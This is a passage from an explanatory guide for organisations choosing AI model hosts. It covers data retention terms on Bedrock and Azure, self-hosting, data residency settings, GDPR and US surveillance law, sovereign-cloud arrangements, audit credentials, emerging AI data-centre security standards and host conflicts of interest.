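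OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock are also an exception. AWS keeps their flagged traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, unless an eligible customer obtains zero retention. Google Cloud states that prompt logging is off by default for partner and open models. However, Google may log prompts to its own models to detect abuse, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Customers have to take specific steps to avoid this logging.

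A change to abuse-monitoring storage for OpenAI models on Azure is worth checking after it is made. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy for life-science companies, advises looking in the resource's technical description for an attribute named ContentLogging with the value "false". If the attribute is missing, the storage is still on.

### How Bedrock's terms changed in June 2026

An earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* said that Bedrock's abuse checks were fully automated and that no person had access to customers' prompts. Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, required customers to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that security teams had no advance notice. Chris Farris, a cloud security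 researcher, complained that AWS had publicised the model but barely mentioned the policy control that could block the sharing.

The requirement applied only to customers who opted in, and older Claude models kept their terms. But many companies had approved Bedrock because prompts never left AWS. Hospitals also had to check whether their health-data agreement with AWS covered Anthropic. On 12 June, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users, citing a US export control directive. Customers that had moved their work to Fable in the preceding three days had given up their old privacy terms and then lost access to the model.

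AWS has since replaced the sharing arrangement with its own review, and the old setting no longer sends anything to Anthropic, but the 30-day storage remains. Under Anthropic's *Covered Models*, eligible customers can use Fable with zero retention for a limited time, while Anthropic introduces a scheme that lets them keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. AWS says its version of the exemption ends on 31 December 2026. The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests a broader retreat than Anthropic's terms support, but the article lists useful questions for buyers, such as whether "zero retention" also covers logs, usage records and safety signals.

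An organisation can protect itself from some of these changes on AWS, where an administrator can forbid every retention mode except "none" across all of the company's accounts. As intended, Fable then stops working unless the account has an exemption for zero retention, which Anthropic decides whether to grant for Claude models. Without such a rule, retention is set separately in each AWS region, so a team may secure one region and leave another open. InfoQ also warned that the newer Bedrock interface records changes under a different event name, so existing security alerts could miss someone switching retention on.

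### The argument over self-hosting

When a customer runs an open model on its own machines, neither the model developer's reviewers nor a cloud company's operators can read its data, and the developer's retention rules don't apply. This arrangement would also have protected a customer from the events of June, because no supplier can withdraw a copy the customer already holds. If the customer rents the machines instead, the developer still has no access, but the company that owns the hardware can inspect what runs on it.

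The organisation then takes over the provider's security work. Its staff must secure the operating system, the software that runs the model and the network, and watch for intruders. They also choose the open-source components and check them for tampering. A small team can easily leave a test server open to the internet or give every engineer the administrator password.

New flaws also have to be fixed quickly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* gives 10 hours as the time needed to turn a new flaw into an attack. At that pace, attackers can use a flaw that becomes known at 6 p.m. on Friday by 4 a.m. on Saturday. If the team returns at 9 a.m. on Monday, the system will have been open to attack for 53 hours. Keeping one person on duty all week takes 168 hours, or just over four full-time employees before holidays and sickness, and few small companies will hire that many people for one model.

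Separating duties is equally hard in a small organisation. RAND's SL3 calls for more than one person to approve access to weights, and a company with two administrators can't maintain that rule when one is ill. The same two people can probably read every prompt. It may be worse for colleagues to read a salary file or a complaint about a manager than for an approved reviewer at a distant company to do so. The organisation can use its logs to hold the administrators to account, but only if somebody else controls those logs.

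There are also good reasons to doubt providers. A large service holds data from many customers, which makes it a more valuable target than one company's server. Even leading developers make ordinary mistakes, as the reported misuse of Mythos Preview suggests. A self-hosted model that only a few internal machines can reach is less exposed to attack, and its owner can schedule updates without having to accommodate thousands of other customers.

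Self-hosting reduces the overall risk of a leak only if it removes more risk from the provider than it adds through the organisation's own mistakes. Both are hard to estimate, and providers' descriptions of their own controls are not independent evidence. The decision therefore has to rest on which party the organisation has particular reason to distrust and whether its own team can run the systems securely.

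Owned machines are usually the better choice when the data is secret, the team is capable and an open model is good enough. They are also a strong option when a legal duty rules out every available provider. A company that is only uneasy about sending business documents elsewhere, and has one part-time administrator, will probably be safer using a model service with a confirmed zero-retention arrangement. Encrypted model services may narrow the gap between owned machines and a provider by preventing the operator from reading data in memory, but the customer then has to trust the hardware.

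A middle option is to use an open model on a cloud company's model service. The cloud company patches and guards the machines, and the model's developer never receives the prompts. The cloud company may also retain less data. For example, AWS exempts OpenAI's open gpt-oss models on Bedrock from the storage it applies to OpenAI's proprietary models. The X-ray company could run its hospital-report summariser this way if the location and contract terms meet its legal duties. It would still need to control its own logs, and AWS would still own the machines on which the reports become readable.

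## Data residency: provider settings and the law behind them

Most large providers let business customers choose where their data is stored, and some also let them choose where the model runs. Customers can make this choice in a few minutes, but they need longer to find out what the setting doesn't cover. These settings also don't change which governments have legal power over the provider.

### Setting a region with three providers

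The table compares the controls in Anthropic's *Data residency*, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* and the Bedrock documentation from AWS.

| Service | Storage | Inference | Price | How the customer checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | United States only | United States, or anywhere | US-only costs 1.1 times the standard rate | A field in every reply |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Ten countries or regions | Europe, the United States or the United Arab Emirates | No extra charge | Workspace details in the settings |
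| Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model's retention terms | One AWS region, a group of regions such as the EU, or anywhere | No surcharge for a group of regions; worldwide routing is cheaper for some models | The model identifier in each request |

A developer who calls the Claude API chooses where inference runs by setting inference_geo to "us" or "global", which is the default. A separate setting controls where data is stored and where supporting work, such as running code, takes place. Neither setting has a European option, so a company that needs European inference has to use Claude through a cloud company. US-only inference costs 10% more than the standard rate on Claude 4.6 and later models. Older models return an error if a request includes inference_geo.

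Even when "us" is the default, a developer can still ask for "global" in an individual request. To prevent that, an administrator must also remove "global" from the list of allowed locations. The customer should save the location field from every reply and set an alert for any unexpected value. This works well for catching the customer's own mistakes but is weaker evidence about Anthropic, which fills in the field itself.

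The Claude apps have a separate switch for US-only inference that covers the whole organisation, including background work such as writing conversation titles. According to Anthropic's *Enable US-only inference for your organization*, it is available only on Enterprise plans that charge by usage, so a company on a Team plan won't see it.

OpenAI offers more regions for storage than for inference. A British, Indian or Japanese customer can keep its saved chats in its own country, but OpenAI doesn't promise to run the model there. A customer that wants inference residency must first have data residency in the same region. Changes to the inference setting apply only to new conversations, so old chats may still run in the previous location. A customer that buys ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace can store data in any of the ten regions but can get inference residency only in the United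 States.

OpenAI's API customers can use data residency only if they qualify. In a forum post, *How can an API customer become eligible for EU data residency?*, a developer in the EU says they asked OpenAI's sales team how to qualify and received only an automated introduction to the API. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but customers should get their eligibility confirmed in writing before building a product around a European region.

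On Bedrock, the developer chooses where a request is processed through the model identifier. An identifier without a prefix keeps the request in one AWS region, such as Frankfurt. A prefix such as "eu" allows any supported region in that geographic group, and "global" allows any supported commercial region. Changing the prefix can therefore send prompts to another continent. Some regions belong to two groups. From Sydney, "au" keeps a request in Australia, whereas "apac" can send it elsewhere in Asia Pacific.

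Newer models often have fewer routing options. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 are available from Frankfurt with European or worldwide routing, but not with processing kept in that region. Fable 5.1 is available there only with worldwide routing. A requirement to keep data in Germany would exclude all three on ordinary Bedrock, while a requirement to keep it in the EU would exclude only Fable. AWS also offers regional routing for Claude from London and Zurich, neither of which is in the EU. A customer whose contract says "EU" should ask for the list of regions that can receive its requests.

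### What the settings leave out, and how to notice

OpenAI's inference residency covers work on GPUs, but CPUs elsewhere may still handle data. OpenAI gives the example of extracting text from an uploaded PDF or Word file. If a hospital in Lyon uploads a discharge letter as a PDF, a machine outside Europe may process the whole letter before the model in Europe receives it. The hospital can avoid that step by extracting the text on its own computers, but this doesn't guarantee that the text stays in Europe, because request routing may also happen outside the region.

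| Gap | What can leave the region | How a customer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Connected services | Text that the model sends to Slack, Google Drive, a web search or another outside tool | List the enabled connections and check where each company processes data |
| Excluded features | Content in test versions and other features outside the commitment | Compare the features that staff use with the provider's list after every release |
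| File handling and routing | Readable text on its way to the model | Ask the provider which steps run where, since the customer can't see this from outside |
| Logs and account data | Logins, billing details, usage statistics and workspace names | Read the definition of "customer content" and check what falls outside it |
| Support staff abroad | Anything an engineer opens while solving a problem | Ask where support staff work and request records of their access |
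| Subcontractors | Data that the provider passes to other companies | Read the list of subcontractors and their countries, and subscribe to changes |

Some of these gaps are easy to overlook because the data seems harmless. A workspace name counts as metadata, for example, so a workspace named after an unannounced merger could reveal the deal. If a separate company outside Europe opens a record stored in Germany to provide remote support, European regulators treat this as an international transfer even though the file never moved.

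The exclusions can also change quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* excluded the web version of Codex, its coding tool, and offered only GPT-5.2 with inference in the United Arab Emirates. By November, OpenAI had added Codex to the features with regional storage and moved the Emirates to the GPT-5.6 family. It had also dropped the word "guarantees" for the location of GPU work and wrote instead that inference residency "keeps" this work in the region. The new wording may have no legal effect, but a customer that relies on a location promise needs it in the contract, because the provider can edit a help page at any time.

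The X-ray company could check its settings before it sends any real patient records:

1. It writes down the required location for storage and for inference, and the law or contract behind each.
2. It sets both locations, then blocks all the others if the provider allows that.
3. It sends an invented patient report in every way that staff will use: typed, uploaded and through any connected service.
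4. It checks the location field or model identifier for each request, and looks for copies in logs and connected accounts.
5. It deliberately asks for a forbidden location and confirms that the request fails.
6. It repeats the test when it adopts a new model or feature.

The test can't show where a provider's support staff sit or whether a server abroad briefly handled the text. The company has to rely on contract terms and audits for those.

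### When personal data may leave Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't require personal data to stay in Europe. It sets conditions for sending data outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. A company that wants to send prompts to an American provider works through them in order:

1. **Look for an adequacy decision.** Under Article 45, the European Commission can decide that a country protects personal data to a standard comparable with the EU's. Data can then go there without further safeguards.
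2. **If there is none, choose another legal tool.** Article 46 allows several, and the most common is a set of standard contractual clauses that the sender and the recipient both sign.
3. **Check whether the tool works in practice.** The sender must assess whether the law in the destination country would prevent the recipient from keeping its promises.
4. **Add protection or stop.** If the assessment finds a problem, the sender needs extra measures, such as encryption, that solve it. Otherwise it can't make the transfer, except in narrow cases.

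The last two steps come from the Schrems II judgment of 2020, in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, struck down Privacy Shield, the agreement that then covered data transfers to the United States. The court had struck down its predecessor, Safe Harbor, in 2015. In both cases, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found that US surveillance practices fell short of European standards on privacy and the right to a remedy. Standard clauses remained valid after Schrems II, but companies now had to check the law of the country receiving the data before signing them.

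AI services have difficulty meeting this test because inference normally needs readable text. A company can encrypt a backup, keep the key in Europe and store the file in the United States with little legal risk. After the Schrems II ruling, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, considered cloud services that need readable data. It could not think of a technical measure that would protect such data from a government with excessive powers of access.

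### The current agreement with the United States

The Commission adopted a third adequacy decision in July 2023, for the EU-US Data Privacy Framework. The framework covers only US companies that have joined it, so a customer should check that the legal entity named in its contract is on the list of participants. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports more than 3,700 participants. An executive order limits what US intelligence agencies may collect, and a new body, the Data Protection Review Court, hears complaints from Europeans.

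The framework was still in force in November 2026, but a challenge to it had reached the Court of Justice. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, argues that the review court isn't independent and that US agencies collect data in bulk without sufficient safeguards. The EU's General Court rejected his case in September 2025. It held that bulk collection needs judicial review afterwards but not permission beforehand, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*. On appeal, Latombe is asking the Court of Justice to annul the Commission's decision, as recorded in EUR-Lex's *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe* (2025).

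The critics' case grew stronger in January 2025, when the US government removed three of the five members of the board that oversees the framework's intelligence safeguards. Satish (2026) explains in *Third Time's the Charm?* that this left the board too small to take formal decisions. Scott (2026) adds in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying* that the limits on surveillance rest on an executive order rather than legislation. A president can revoke an executive order without Congress's approval.

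The US Supreme Court then ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces the promises that companies make under the framework, and the European Commission's decision refers explicitly to the FTC's independence. The European Data Protection Board asked the European Commission in July 2026 to review the framework. noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, argues in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the ruling has major implications for transfers. Schrems is preparing his own complaint.

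Officials on both sides told Duball they saw no threat to the framework. A US official pointed out that the FTC can still enforce the companies' promises. Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the ruling concerns commercial enforcement more than government access to data, and that it doesn't affect standard clauses. Both officials were defending an agreement they help to run, but Klingvall's distinction is useful. If the Court of Justice objected only to the FTC's loss of independence, companies could probably fall back on standard clauses. If it accepted Latombe's objections to surveillance, those clauses would be at risk too, because the same US agencies could reach the same data.

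A European customer can prepare by signing standard clauses now, to take effect if the framework fails, and by choosing European storage and inference where possible, which would leave fewer transfers to fix. The customer should also know how long it would take to move the workload to another provider.

Satish warns of large class actions, citing *Bindl v Commission*, in which the General Court awarded an individual damages for an unlawful data transfer in January 2025. The court awarded only €400, and the defendant was an EU institution, which is covered by a separate data-protection law. The case makes claims against companies more plausible but gives little indication of what they would cost.

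### What US authorities can demand from a US company

The CLOUD Act of 2018 lets US authorities demand data in a provider's possession, custody or control even when it is stored outside the United States, so keeping data in Europe doesn't put it beyond their reach. Richard (2025) notes in *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report to the French Senate, that a US judge must first issue a warrant, which requires reasonable grounds to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime within US jurisdiction.

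The provider can contest the warrant. The act includes a specific way to object when disclosure would break another country's law, but only if that country has an agreement with the United States. By the end of 2025, only Britain and Australia had one in force. For other countries, the provider has to ask the court to weigh the two states' interests under the general principle of comity. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order isn't a sufficient reason to hand over personal data unless an international agreement supports it. A US provider with European customers can therefore face conflicting legal duties.

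Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is a separate power that allows US agencies to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States, with the help of American providers and without a warrant for each target. Congress renewed it in 2026. Secrecy rules make its use hard to measure from outside. Google's representative told a French parliamentary inquiry that US companies may publish the number of requests only in broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

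The inquiry questioned Microsoft, Google and AWS under oath in May 2026. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft reported one disclosure of a private company's data in three years and none involving European public administrations. AWS's representative said the company had never given the US government data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States, and that this count included secret requests. Latombe, who was chairing, asked how a company could publish an exact count when some demands are secret. Disclosures of business data appear to be rare, but no outsider can fully check the figures.

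Other jurisdictions also have laws with this reach. The EU's e-evidence regulation lets an authority in one member state order a provider to produce data wherever it is stored. Richard also cites a Chinese law that requires companies to help the country's intelligence services at home and abroad, and an Indian law that requires data holders to supply information for certain state purposes. A customer that leaves an American provider exchanges one set of legal powers for another, and should ask which of them actually threatens its data.

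### The order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

A court order in a private lawsuit can also override a provider's promises. In 2025, the *New York Times* and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, of the federal court in Manhattan, ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

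OpenAI objected, but a district judge left the order in place. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, as well as API customers without zero data retention. OpenAI told customers that ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API accounts with zero data retention were unaffected. Its duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold material it had already preserved. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

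The US court could order the chats preserved because it had authority over the company that controlled them. It didn't need the CLOUD Act or surveillance powers, and the people who had written the chats weren't parties to the case. If a provider promises to delete data in 30 days, a court can still order it preserved during that time. With zero data retention, there is normally no stored text to preserve, although the exceptions for flagged content and file features still apply. Customers can ask the provider to promise prompt notice of any preservation order, unless the law forbids it, so that they can stop sending sensitive material.

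### Health records in France, personal data in China

The GDPR sets a minimum, and rules for particular sectors or countries can be stricter. France requires companies that host health records for care providers to hold HDS certification. Since May 2026, every certified host has had to meet the 2024 version of the standard, which requires them to store the data physically within the European Economic Area. An American-owned company can be certified, but every host must disclose any access from outside that area and any exposure to foreign laws that could force it to release data.

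If the X-ray company summarises reports for a French hospital, it therefore needs a certified host as well as a European region. It should check that the certificate covers the AI service and not only the provider's storage or virtual machines. In the US, HIPAA, the federal medical privacy law, requires a signed agreement between the hospital and its provider but has no general rule that records must stay in the country.

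China's data localisation rules are much stricter. Its Personal Information Protection Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and other companies that handle personal data above an official threshold, to store data collected in China inside the country. They need a legal basis to send it abroad, and a government security assessment if the export is large or sensitive. Under rules from March 2024, a company outside the critical sectors generally needs an assessment once it exports the personal data of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive data on more than 10,000. The law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

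These limits are harder to follow with an AI service because every prompt can export data. A Chinese clinic that sends patient notes to a model in Singapore transfers sensitive data with each request, even if the provider deletes it immediately. OpenAI lists no residency region in China, and Bedrock's regional groups don't include one either. A company with a large Chinese workload will usually need a separate system there with a locally available model, and it must make sure that central logging and remote support don't send data out of China without approval.

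### Whether a US company's European region is sovereign

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French approval. He replied, "No, I cannot guarantee it," as translated in PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. Heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the question concerned data from UGAP, the central purchasing body for schools, town halls and other public institutions.

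At the same hearing, Microsoft's technical director for the public sector said that European customers' data had not left the EU since January 2025, whether in storage, in transit or during processing, and that contracts guaranteed this. Carniaux's answer is compatible with that statement because it concerned who can demand the data, not where it is. His answer was about legal duty and doesn't show that a disclosure took place. He told the senators that no European company had been affected in recent years. Microsoft's representative gave no details of the single private-sector case the company reported a year later, so it may be more recent or involve a company outside Europe.

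In the 2026 inquiry, the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, pressed the companies on whether they would have to hand over data once they had lost every appeal. Google's representative said the company follows the orders of judges in the countries where it operates. The other companies pointed again to their record and their technical protections, and Chatelain took the lack of a clear answer as a yes. Her reading is reasonable, since no large company can promise to disobey its own country's courts indefinitely.

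One of the providers' three main answers is a separate European organisation. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026 and told the inquiry that it is physically and operationally isolated from the company's other regions, that European staff run it, and that it could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. This arrangement reduces the risk from foreign support staff and from a sudden loss of service. It offers less protection against the CLOUD Act, because Amazon still owns the business and a US court could find that the parent company controls the data.

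Another answer is to let a European company run American technology. Thales, a French defence company, controls S3NS, which uses Google's cloud software. Google has a non-voting observer's seat. Orange and Capgemini own a similar company, Bleu, that uses Microsoft's software. Google and Microsoft don't run these services, so a demand to either shouldn't give US authorities direct access to the data. Both services still depend on American technology, and Microsoft acknowledged in 2025 that a break in the supply would affect Bleu.

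Customers can also encrypt their data with keys they hold themselves. The provider then cannot open stored files by itself, so a court order can produce only encrypted data. Microsoft and AWS both made this argument to the inquiry, and it is convincing for archives and backups. Prompts are readable during inference, so they also need confidential computing.

European sovereignty criteria vary in strictness. France's SecNumCloud, a qualification awarded by the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, requires protection from non-European laws as well as strong security. It also caps the share of a provider that non-European companies may own at 24% individually and 39% collectively. Google's representative accepted that Google can't qualify. S3NS qualified in December 2025 for infrastructure, platforms and containers, but not for ready-made software services.

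The European Commission published a Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for its own purchasing. The framework rates providers from level 0 to level 4 in eight areas, including legal jurisdiction, control of data and AI, daily operations and the supply chain, and a buyer can set a minimum level for each area. According to Google's testimony, the Commission has since selected a consortium that includes S3NS for some of its sensitive work, so American software doesn't automatically disqualify a service.

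Whether a region is sovereign therefore depends on the wording of the customer's requirement:

| Requirement | Ordinary EU region of a US cloud company | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | European company running US software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and inference in the EU | Yes, if the model supports both | Yes | Yes |
| Only European staff operate it | Not by default | Yes, according to AWS | Depends on the operator; check remote support |
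| No US parent that a court could command | No | No | Yes |
| Works without the US supplier | No | AWS says it can | For a time, but updates may stop |

French law requires central government bodies to use protected hosting for particularly sensitive data. The bill Richard examined would have extended a similar duty to all public data, including that of local councils. She supported the aim but thought the bill went too far. Excluding foreign suppliers from contracts for routine data could count as unlawful discrimination, and ANSSI advised that foreign powers aren't equally interested in all the data a public body holds. France's competition authority also feared that the cost of qualifying would shut out young European companies. In December 2025, the Senate committee limited the bill to sensitive data, exempted towns with fewer than 30,000 inhabitants and moved the starting date to 2030.

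Cost is another reason to keep the rule narrow. Richard cites a finding by France's national auditor that SecNumCloud services cost 25% to 40% more than the same provider's ordinary ones. A workload that costs €100,000 a year on ordinary services would cost €125,000 to €140,000, possibly with fewer models to choose from. The extra cost is reasonable for a ministry's sensitive files or research that a foreign state might want, but hard to justify for the X-ray company's website assistant. The company can probably run its hospital summaries in an ordinary European region with a certified host, unless the hospital's contract requires immunity from foreign law.

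## Judging a provider: audits, ownership, contract terms and exit

Once a buyer has settled the arrangement and the location, only a few hosts usually remain. The buyer can save effort by starting with the quickest checks. It reads the audit reports first, then asks who the provider's staff are and where they work, looks at who owns the provider and what else it sells, negotiates the contract, and finally rehearses leaving. Reading a report takes an afternoon, while a rehearsal can take weeks, so the buyer can skip the later steps for a provider that fails early.

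### What SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP test

Most established providers hold at least one of these credentials.

| Credential | What the assessor checks | Time it covers | What to read first |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm tests the provider's controls against criteria for security. The provider may add availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy | Type 1: a single date. Type 2: a period, often 6 to 12 months | The description of the system, the dates and the failed tests |
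| ISO 27001 | A certification body checks that the provider has a working process for finding security risks, choosing controls and reviewing them | Three years, with yearly visits | The scope, and the list of controls the provider chose to apply |
| FedRAMP | An assessor tests a cloud service against SP 800-53, a catalogue of controls from NIST, so that US federal agencies can use it | Continuing, with regular monitoring | Which services the authorisation covers, and at what level of sensitivity |

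The scope is the set of services, sites and staff that the assessor examined. Suppose the X-ray company wants to train its image-reading model at a GPU company whose SOC 2 report covers only the customer portal and the billing system. Even if the auditor found no problems, the report gives no assurance about the servers that will hold the checkpoints. If the GPU company rents space in another firm's building, its auditor may also leave out the landlord, an approach known in SOC 2 reporting as the carve-out method. The buyer then needs the landlord's report as well, because the landlord's guards decide who gets near the machines.

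A Type 1 report describes the controls on one day and gives no evidence that anybody followed them afterwards. A Type 2 report includes tests on samples from several months, but a report for January to June doesn't cover a data centre that opened in August. Guo and Tomlinson argue that snapshots of either kind suit AI sites badly because operators keep updating models and moving data. They want automatic, real-time logging wherever data is handled. A buyer can ask the provider for a recent extract from any such logs.

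A provider with excellent audits might still lose a customer's model for reasons unrelated to the audits' scope or period. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a study by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared the security needs of sites that train leading models with widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and SP 800-53. It concluded that the most commonly used standards were not designed for AI training. For example, they don't define weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical data, so an auditor has no particular reason to test who can copy them. In a routine test of access rights, the auditor might confirm that a manager approved each of 25 new staff accounts, yet miss a forgotten automated account that still has permission to read every checkpoint.

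Network inspection leaves another gap. Standard advice is to inspect mainly the traffic that enters or leaves a site, but most of the traffic in a training run passes between accelerators, where the usual inspection points don't exist.

The Foundation doesn't conclude that buyers should ignore the old standards. It considers many of their controls essential and recommends adding AI-specific ones to the strictest SP 800-53 baseline. Its analysis also covers only sites with a single owner and tenant, used for training, so a host that serves many customers raises further questions. For a data owner with ordinary business documents, a recent Type 2 report with the right scope is still good evidence. A model owner should treat it as the entry requirement and ask four more questions:

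- Where does the provider store checkpoints and their backups?
- Which people and which programs can read them?
- When did someone last review that list?
- Who would receive an alert if an administrator copied a terabyte tonight?

It is a bad sign if a provider sends a logo or certificate number instead of its audit report, or still offers a Type 1 report years after opening. A report that lists failed tests, with the cause of each failure and a date for its repair, is less worrying than a flawless report that covers very little. An outside review of the server design, such as the one AWS obtained for its Nitro system, can answer technical questions that a general certificate doesn't.

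### AI data-centre standards in 2026

Several bodies started to fill these gaps in 2026, but their work ranges from a published specification to the title of a talk, and providers' sales material can make it hard to tell them apart.

NIST's draft SP 800-239, by Guo and Tomlinson, analyzes threats including theft and poisoning of models, hostile customers on shared machines, insiders, compromised suppliers, tampered firmware, denial of service, defective chips and attacks that use AI. It counts AI agents as possible insiders because they act with some autonomy inside the site. A buyer can therefore ask which automated agents hold administrator rights, a question older questionnaires tend to omit.

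The draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, the building, power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to a related project, although it describes supply-chain attacks. It therefore doesn't cover physical access or bribery of repair staff, two of the most direct ways to reach a machine.

NIST published the draft of SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026 and accepted comments until 25 September, according to Guo and Tomlinson. Following it is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects that a final version may enter government procurement and commercial contracts, as SP 800-53 did. For now, a provider that claims to be "SP 800-239 compliant" is referring to a draft that makes basic recommendations and offers no certificate.

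The European standards body ETSI has published TS 104 033, a technical specification for platforms that host AI. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes requirements that include a ban on remote login to the most powerful administrator accounts, isolation between customers who share an accelerator, and protection of models in storage, in transit and during processing. The specification also provides for separate encryption keys for each customer and a "Model Bill of Materials", a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained. These are useful items for a questionnaire, but they concern the platform, so a buyer still has to ask about the people who run it.

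The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes a set of voluntary AI controls. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (22 June 2026) describe how to audit a cloud provider against them. The controls call for an independent audit at least once a year. Auditors should also check a sample of promised fixes to see whether the provider followed up on them, and request records of disaster-recovery tests. A customer can ask for the same evidence. Because the guidelines leave much to the auditor's judgement, two providers that cite them may have been audited very differently.

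RAND and CAISI, the NIST centre that works on AI security, may eventually publish something closer to a test. NIST's programme for a July 2026 workshop lists talks on a "RAND SL3 Standard" and on CAISI's "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework", but neither document seems to have been published by early December. CAISI's framework may also be listed under CAISSI, the name the centre was using by October, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

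The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released in May, covers the most demanding level. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a site design with one-way data links, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends this design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, so it is of little use for judging an ordinary host. There is no equivalent text for SL3, which would matter to far more buyers because most owners of valuable weights should ask for that level.

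Even a finished standard needs somebody to enforce it. RAND has outlined several enforcement schemes, including a government regime for high-risk developers, a programme that authorises developers for federal use and an industry consortium that certifies its members. Until one exists, the buyer has to check compliance. If a provider says it "aligns with" a standard, the buyer should ask which version it means, which requirements it has met and who verified them.

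### The engineers in China who worked on US defence systems

The news organisation ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Department of Defense. The department allowed only US citizens and permanent residents to access sensitive data, so the engineers did not enter commands themselves. They sent instructions to Americans with security clearances, known as digital escorts, who typed them in. ProPublica found that escorts often had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised. Such an escort can confirm that a command came from the right person but may not recognise that it is harmful.

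Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors followed US government requirements, that engineers abroad had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it had told the government about the escorts during the authorisation process. A few days after the report, Microsoft said engineers in China would no longer provide technical help for the department's cloud services. The department later ordered an outside audit of the programme.

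The services had their government authorisations throughout. In August 2025, ProPublica described a security plan that Microsoft had submitted to the department, which mentioned escorted access but not that any of the engineers worked in China. This finding is compatible with Microsoft's defence, because Microsoft could disclose the escorts and still leave out the fact that would have made an official ask questions. ProPublica did not report any theft or sabotage through the arrangement, so the case is evidence about disclosure and not about how often such access leads to harm.

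The buyer should therefore ask the provider to name every country from which a person, including contractors and supervised staff, can view, type or dictate a command that runs on the customer's machines. "Only cleared staff have access" is a weak answer because it was roughly true of the escort arrangement. "No direct access" is also weak unless the provider explains what indirect access means. A provider that uses escorts should be able to say what training they have, whether they can refuse a command and how often they have refused.

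### Hosts that compete with their customers or invest in them

A provider may have commercial reasons to use what it learns from customers, even if its staff are loyal. The conflict is clearest when the provider builds competing models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do so while hosting models from other developers. SpaceX joined them in February 2026 when it merged with xAI, the developer of the Grok models (Fortune, 2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for data-centre capacity, which would be $15 billion a year to a direct competitor.

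Such a host could lose the contract, face a lawsuit and scare off its other customers if it copied a customer's weights, so quieter kinds of misuse are more plausible. The host can learn from its own billing records how many chips a customer rents, when a training run starts and how fast demand for a service is growing. In a shortage, it can also give its own models the newest chips first.

A large contract gives the customer some protection, since few companies would risk losing $15 billion a year to learn about a customer's operations. A small customer lacks that leverage, but it can ask for a clause that limits the use of operational data to running and billing the service, a separation between hosting staff and model-building staff, and a guaranteed amount of capacity. A promise of fairness is not enough if the provider can't name the manager responsible for the separation.

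A cloud company that owns part of a developer it hosts has a reason to protect the developer's weights, because a theft would reduce the value of its stake. However, the developer may find it harder to change supplier or complain in public, and other customers worry that the host will favour the company it partly owns. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has similar incentives. Its chief financial officer, quoted in Fortune (2026), says it has put nearly $50 billion into AI laboratories, though it mostly supplies hosts instead of operating the machines itself. The X-ray company should ask whether its host has invested in another maker of image-reading software, and take note if the host objects to the question.

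### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

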